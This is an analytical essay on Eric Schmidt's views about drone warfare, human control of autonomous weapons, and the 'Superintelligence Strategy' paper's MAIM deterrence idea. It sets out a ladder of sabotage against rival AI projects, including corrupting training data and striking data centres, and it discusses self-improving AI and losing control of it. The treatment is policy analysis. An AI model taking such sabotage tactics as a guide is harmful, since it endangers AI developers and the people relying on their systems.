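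American drones therefore improved quickly, and several companies can now build them without Chinese motors or batteries, but price and volume remain the problem. The Pentagon said the second group of drones was cheaper, but $300 million for 60,000 drones is $5,000 each, the same as the first round's maximum of $150 million for 30,000. These budgets may include ground equipment, so they are only a rough guide to the price of an aircraft. Ukraine was on course to make about seven million drones in 2026, largely by buying Chinese parts, according to The Cipher Brief. At that rate, it would make 60,000 drones in about three days.

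Parts factories will need time to catch up. At four motors each, 60,000 quadcopters need 240,000 motors, before spares. The US Army opened its own motor production line in Pennsylvania only on 30 June 2026, according to the Pentagon's contract management agency, DCMA. An $800 million government loan to the drone maker Performance Drone Works is meant to expand the supply of motors, electronics and other parts. For now, the competition supports Schmidt's view that the West lacks factories more than it lacks clever designs.

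### Human control and the "asymmetry of restraint"

Schmidt expects people to move from being in the loop, approving each strike, to being on the loop, supervising many weapons and intervening if something looks wrong. He told Gardels that this was a software version of how commanders have always delegated decisions to subordinates.

Part of Schmidt's case is that once the enemy jams a drone's link, the drone either becomes useless or finishes the attack alone. In his interview with Gardels, he predicts that every serious military will let it finish. This is a strong argument if the pilot has already chosen a target. A drone that loses its signal ten seconds before hitting a tank is still carrying out a human decision, although the pilot can no longer call it off if an ambulance pulls up alongside.

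If a drone loses contact on the way to the front, jamming is a much weaker reason to let it look for its own target. An army can afford to lose a cheap drone, and it has other ways to keep the link. Skycutter's winning model can fly on a fibre-optic cable, and Schmidt's own drones reportedly resist jamming, which would also make full autonomy less necessary.

Schmidt also warns of what he calls the "asymmetry of restraint". If one side's drones need human approval and the other side's do not, the more cautious side may lose battles and soldiers. Schmidt compares this to poison gas in the First World War, when armies abandoned their earlier commitments not to use it after one side did. He doubts that democracies could keep requiring human approval for long, and presents this as a danger they should recognise before they face it.

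If autonomy brings a real advantage, the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by dropping human approval whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither did. Waiting five seconds for approval matters little when a drone has been circling for an hour, but it could matter a great deal when hundreds of drones attack at once.

The history of gas after 1918 is more encouraging than Schmidt's example suggests. States banned its use in war in 1925, and the main powers in Europe did not use it on the battlefield in the Second World War, although they had large stocks. Fear of retaliation was probably a major reason. But an agreement on drones would be harder to enforce, because the same aircraft could operate with or without human approval, depending on its software.

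Schmidt makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where he wants people to stay in the loop because a mistake could end civilisation and the case for speed is weakest. He cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Schmidt fears that an automated system would work exactly as designed, but on bad data and too fast for anyone to stop it.

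Conventional weapons can fail in the same way, with fewer deaths each time but many more opportunities for error. People who want limits on autonomous weapons worry especially about drones that choose human targets. The laws of war protect civilians, the wounded and soldiers who surrender. Some Russian soldiers were able to surrender to Ukrainian drones because an operator was watching and understood their gestures. Software that can identify a soldier by his uniform may not recognise that he is surrendering. Human Rights Watch has argued that it could be hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing that neither the commander nor the programmer intended or could have foreseen.

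Supervision on the loop may also give a person little control in practice. If one person oversees 100 drones that all attack within ten minutes, they have at most six seconds on average to review each attack. A supervisor with so little time would probably accept whatever the software proposed.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects can't be predicted well enough, and limit the rest by target, place and duration. Under such rules, an interceptor that hunts Shaheds would raise few objections, since nobody is aboard a Shahed. A drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot chose could also be acceptable, but one that searches a trench for soldiers would not be. This seems a better place to draw the line than between nuclear weapons and everything else, because it would still allow most of the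 autonomy that jamming makes necessary. The rules would not remove the pressure Schmidt describes if Russia or China ignored them.

### Schmidt's conflict of interest

In the January 2024 article that UAS Vision reprinted, Forbes pointed out that Schmidt had promoted drones in the Wall Street Journal and Foreign Affairs without disclosing his own venture. The Wall Street Journal essay appeared a month before the company was formally founded, but the Foreign Affairs essay appeared five months after the founding and discussed the problem the company was trying to solve. According to Forbes's second article, Will Roper, who wrote the 2023 TIME column with Schmidt, was also on the company's team. Disclosure has since improved. The introduction to the Noema interview names White Stork and Swift Beat.

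Schmidt may be right despite his conflict of interest. RUSI's researchers, who do not sell drones, also found that drones did most of the damage to Russian equipment, and military operators tested the Bumblebee against its rivals. The company's work also gives Schmidt knowledge that few commentators have. His conflict of interest is a stronger reason for caution about claims of how well his own drones perform, and about his prediction that human approval of each strike will disappear, since AI that can finish an attack alone is one of the company's selling points. Because he is a billionaire, wanting his ideas proved right may bias him more than the money does.

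## How Superintelligence Strategy ranks drones and superintelligence

In Schmidt's writing on Ukraine, AI mostly supports drones by keeping them on target or helping to plan attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) gives AI a far larger role, arguing that the first country to control an AI vastly better than humans might dominate all others, including nuclear powers. The paper predicts that rivals would sabotage that country's project to prevent this.

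Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. Hendrycks, Wang and Schmidt do not say which parts of the paper each of them wrote. The paper therefore shows what Schmidt was willing to publish under his name, but his own talks are a better guide to his views on any single point.

The strategy has three parts. Under deterrence, great powers threaten to disable any project that could give one of them complete dominance. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and small hostile states, and consists largely of tracking AI chips and guarding the most dangerous models. Competitiveness covers other sources of national strength, including chip factories, drones, laws for AI agents and ways to cope with mass automation. Superintelligence is the main reason for deterrence, while the main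 discussion of drones is two paragraphs under competitiveness.

### Why superintelligence comes first

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", rather than as a weapon to compare with drones. The paper distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those weapons too and do as it liked.

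Superintelligence Strategy counts the "next-generation" drones that a superintelligence might design among possible superweapons, but only as subnuclear ones. It describes today's drones as having a "more conventional yet increasingly pivotal" role on the battlefield, and says general-purpose AI can pose dangers on a larger scale.

The most feared route to superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies of it would be equivalent to a million researchers. Even if progress sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

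A small lead could become a large one this way. Suppose China is six months behind when the United States starts a recursion at ten times the old speed. By the time China reaches the same starting point, American labs will have made five years of progress at the old rate. If China then starts its own recursion at the same speed, it will still be only six months behind by the calendar. The United States would have about six months to turn five years of extra research into something China could not withstand.

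### Tanks, factories and Chinese parts

*Superintelligence Strategy* recognises that inventing a technology is not enough. It gives the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War but Germany adopted more systematically in the Second. The paper applies the same lesson to superintelligence. Even if an AI worked out how to build a complete missile defence, how fast a country could build it might still depend on the industry it already had.

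The tank and missile-defence examples support different lessons. Germany won in 1940 with no more tanks than France and Britain had together, but it concentrated them in armoured divisions and gave them radios. The tank example is therefore better evidence for organising weapons well than for producing more weapons. The missile-defence example is the one that supports Schmidt's September 2026 warning about production.

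How much factories matter also depends on the superweapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not assess this for each weapon, so the last column below is a rough judgement.

| Possible superweapon | Would rivals' nuclear deterrent survive? | What a country would need to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure | Yes | Mostly software |
| Next-generation drones | Yes | Factories, motors, batteries and other parts |
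| "Transparent ocean" that reveals submarines | It would be weaker | Probably sensors across whole oceans |
| Missile defence that stops every retaliatory strike | No | Interceptors and radars in large numbers |

A six-month lead in AI could be long enough to prepare a cyberweapon, but probably not to build drones, at least in the United States, where most of the Pentagon's suppliers were late with their first orders of fairly simple ones. China already has the factories, so it could use the same lead to build drones much faster. The two weapons that threaten nuclear deterrence also seem to need the most construction, which makes a sudden strategic monopoly harder to achieve than the paper's language suggests.

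Superintelligence Strategy lists a secure supply of drones as one of three short-term military priorities, along with AI in command systems and AI for cyberattacks. It warns that China could withhold drone and robot parts from the countries that depend on them "at a decisive juncture". It predicts that almost any country that wants to defend itself will eventually produce drones and robots on a large scale.

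Superintelligence Strategy treats Taiwan, which makes the West's high-end AI chips, as an even greater concern. A Chinese invasion could cut off the supply and give China the lead in AI. The paper does not make the connection, but Schmidt's proposal to defend Taiwan with sea drones would also protect the chips on which the American lead depends. A country that neglected cheap weapons could therefore lose its advantage in AI.

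Hendrycks and colleagues take a position on human control close to what Schmidt later told Gardels. They fear that as battles speed up, humans in the loop will reflexively click "accept, accept, accept". They would put less weight on approval of every minor engagement and more on explicit approval of severe or escalatory attacks, so that a small AI error doesn't set off a "flash war" before anyone can intervene. This would require human approval more often than Schmidt's exception for nuclear weapons, since a conventional strike on another country's capital would presumably count as escalatory too.

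### How MAIM is supposed to work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from the position of a country whose rival is close to superintelligence. The country has a reason to stop the rival's project because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else.

A rival state also has the means to stop an AI project, because attacking one is easier than protecting it. Large data centres stand above ground, where nobody can reliably defend them from hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. A government considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect to lose its project before completion, and may decide not to try.

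*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a ladder of attacks. It begins with espionage, such as hacking the phones or office chats of AI researchers. Next comes covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the victim might blame bad luck for the damage. Above that are open cyberattacks on cooling and power, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. To keep that situation stable, they recommend that governments agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

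The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because under MAIM a country acts first to prevent a rival from gaining a weapon, while under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack. The usual scenario is an American project and a Chinese saboteur, but *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in TIME, reverses the roles and considers how Washington would respond if Beijing were about to pull ahead.

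*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that AI companies protect their models from terrorists but considers it implausible to keep out a superpower. Trying to do so could take years, would drive away the many Chinese nationals who work in American labs, and would alarm Beijing. The paper says superpowers can compete in chips for economic strength and in "drone manufacturing for military power" instead of trying to be the only country with capable AI.

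Drones thus rank as less important than superintelligence but more suitable to race for. A rival's drone factory threatens an army, while a rival's sole control of superintelligence could threaten a country's survival, so the factory is much less likely to provoke an attack in peacetime.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper on AI strategy, explains that security has to be strong enough to stop models from reaching terrorists but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage one another.

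### Whether a great power would settle for drones

MAIM only works if the threat of sabotage is credible. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, but has some chance of success if it carries on. A threat against the project alone therefore gives a determined government little reason to stop.

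Sabotage may also fail to do lasting damage. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers can restore a corrupted model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games the essay's author had seen, American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. A threat to do more than delay a rival would probably have to include targets outside AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

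China might not dare to go that far. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Hendrycks replied to these critics with Adam Khoja, a colleague who had worked closely on the original paper, but without Schmidt. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it is less convincing as a reason for a great power to give up the race, because the strongest pressure still comes from the threat of a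 wider conflict.

A delay could still matter a lot when the gap between the countries is small. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated the chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months, roughly China's present lag. He put a 70% probability on China expecting American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would carry out effective sabotage, and if it did, 60% likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but 25% is far lower than Hendrycks and colleagues imply by calling MAIM the "default".

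The other main objection is that governments may not know when to act. AI improves gradually, and nobody can point to a moment as clear as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might hide data centres or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI's essay calls this circular because, without inspections, a government may not know which project to threaten.

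Hendrycks and Khoja propose a fully automated intelligence recursion as the red line. They expect such a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give a rival time to respond, and they think most labs' security is too lax to keep spies out. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. Nobody has taken down the US power grid, even though American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

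Schmidt told the economist Alan Blinder in 2026 that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, about the output of a nuclear reactor, costs some $50 billion, according to the Ukrainian news site ZN.UA. A data centre that large is hard to hide from satellites. But satellite images cannot show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next AI, so foreign governments would still depend on spies or inspectors for this most important information.

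Even with good information, a government close to superintelligence might not settle for competing in drones. Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States could instead harden its data centres, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this risky but not obviously riskier than poorly coordinated MAIM, and it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. Hendrycks and colleagues make that option more tempting by describing superintelligence as a way to control the fate of every rival.

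The bargain is also uneven. The United States would give up its attempt at a monopoly in frontier AI, where it leads, and compete harder in drones, where China has most of the factories. The West's lead in chips partly makes up for this. Superintelligence Strategy argues that a monopoly was never realistic because China would sabotage any attempt. The case for competing in drones instead therefore depends on how strong the threat of sabotage is, which is the most disputed part of the paper.

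Some of the RAND critics have suggested ways to avoid the choice. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough that countries have less reason to race or fight. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If a country could survive a rival reaching superintelligence first, being first would matter less, and ordinary military strength, including drones, would keep more of its value.

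### Schmidt on China's progress in AI

Schmidt's recent estimates of the AI gap between the US and China are fairly consistent. At an SCSP exhibition in Washington in May 2026, he said that China was less than six months behind, according to ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a Chinese technology report. In the conversation with Blinder, he put the gap at half a year. On 22 October, at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco, he again said about six months, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). In an undated talk summarised by Stellar Moments, he gave a wider range of six to twelve months. The measurements for 2026 suggest a gap of four to eight months, and six months is well within that range.

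His account of how the gap closed is less consistent. In Washington he said that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind. But in a Bloomberg interview, probably from late 2024 and excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he had already dropped an estimate of two to two and a half years and said that new Chinese models seemed to have "caught up or they're very close behind". The sudden narrowing he described in 2026 may therefore partly reflect changes in his impressions.

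In the argument over MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney see a gap of six months as a reason to doubt that any country will gain a decisive lead, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Schmidt seems to take that possibility seriously. In a March 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he discussed the "San Francisco consensus", the expectation that AI will soon begin improving itself. He also spoke about an urgent race with China in robotic hardware.

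Schmidt has also changed his mind about export controls. In Washington he said that he and others in government had worked hard to keep advanced chips out of China, and that the policy had seemed to work but was beginning to fail. Chinese engineers were building top models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, and using software to get around its limits. Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a transcript and summary of what appears to be the same talk, more mildly calls the controls a mixed success.

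That seems to conflict with the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that computing power largely determines what an AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 96.5% correlation between the two, so computing power accounts for about 93% of the variation between the models they compared. But those models span roughly a thousandfold range of computing power. If a Chinese lab had a third of an American rival's computing power, the gap would cover only about a sixth of that range on a logarithmic scale, and clever software could make up much of the difference.

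The controls may yet widen China's lag again, as Ahmed warned in November, so it is too early to call them a failure. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Washington had still not decided whether to bargain with China over the controls or enforce them firmly. Chip tracking in *Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, and it could still do that even if China caught up.

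Schmidt's complaint about open models fits the paper better. In Washington he said he welcomed a real competitor but disliked China's promotion of open-source AI, because the technology was largely outside the control of the United States or anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist, because nobody can recall a model after its release.

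In August 2025, Schmidt and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too fixated on superhuman AI, while China was putting existing AI to use. On the All-In podcast the following month, Schmidt said that China was not pursuing "crazy AGI strategies", meaning huge bets on AI that matches or exceeds general human ability. He attributed this to export controls, which had limited China's hardware, and to capital markets that could not finance such bets. At the Masters of Scale summit, he added that China was ahead in the cost of its models and in how quickly it put them to use, and predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese AI. He also said that China was not an enemy. The state-owned China Daily had reason to highlight that remark, but the remark is compatible with the hope expressed in Superintelligence Strategy that rivals will eventually develop superintelligence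 slowly and under joint supervision.

All this fits the tank example, with China in the role of Germany, better than it fits MAIM. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. If Schmidt is right that China has put its effort into using AI rather than racing to superintelligence, it may be a formidable rival in drones but slow to recognise the American project it is supposed to deter.
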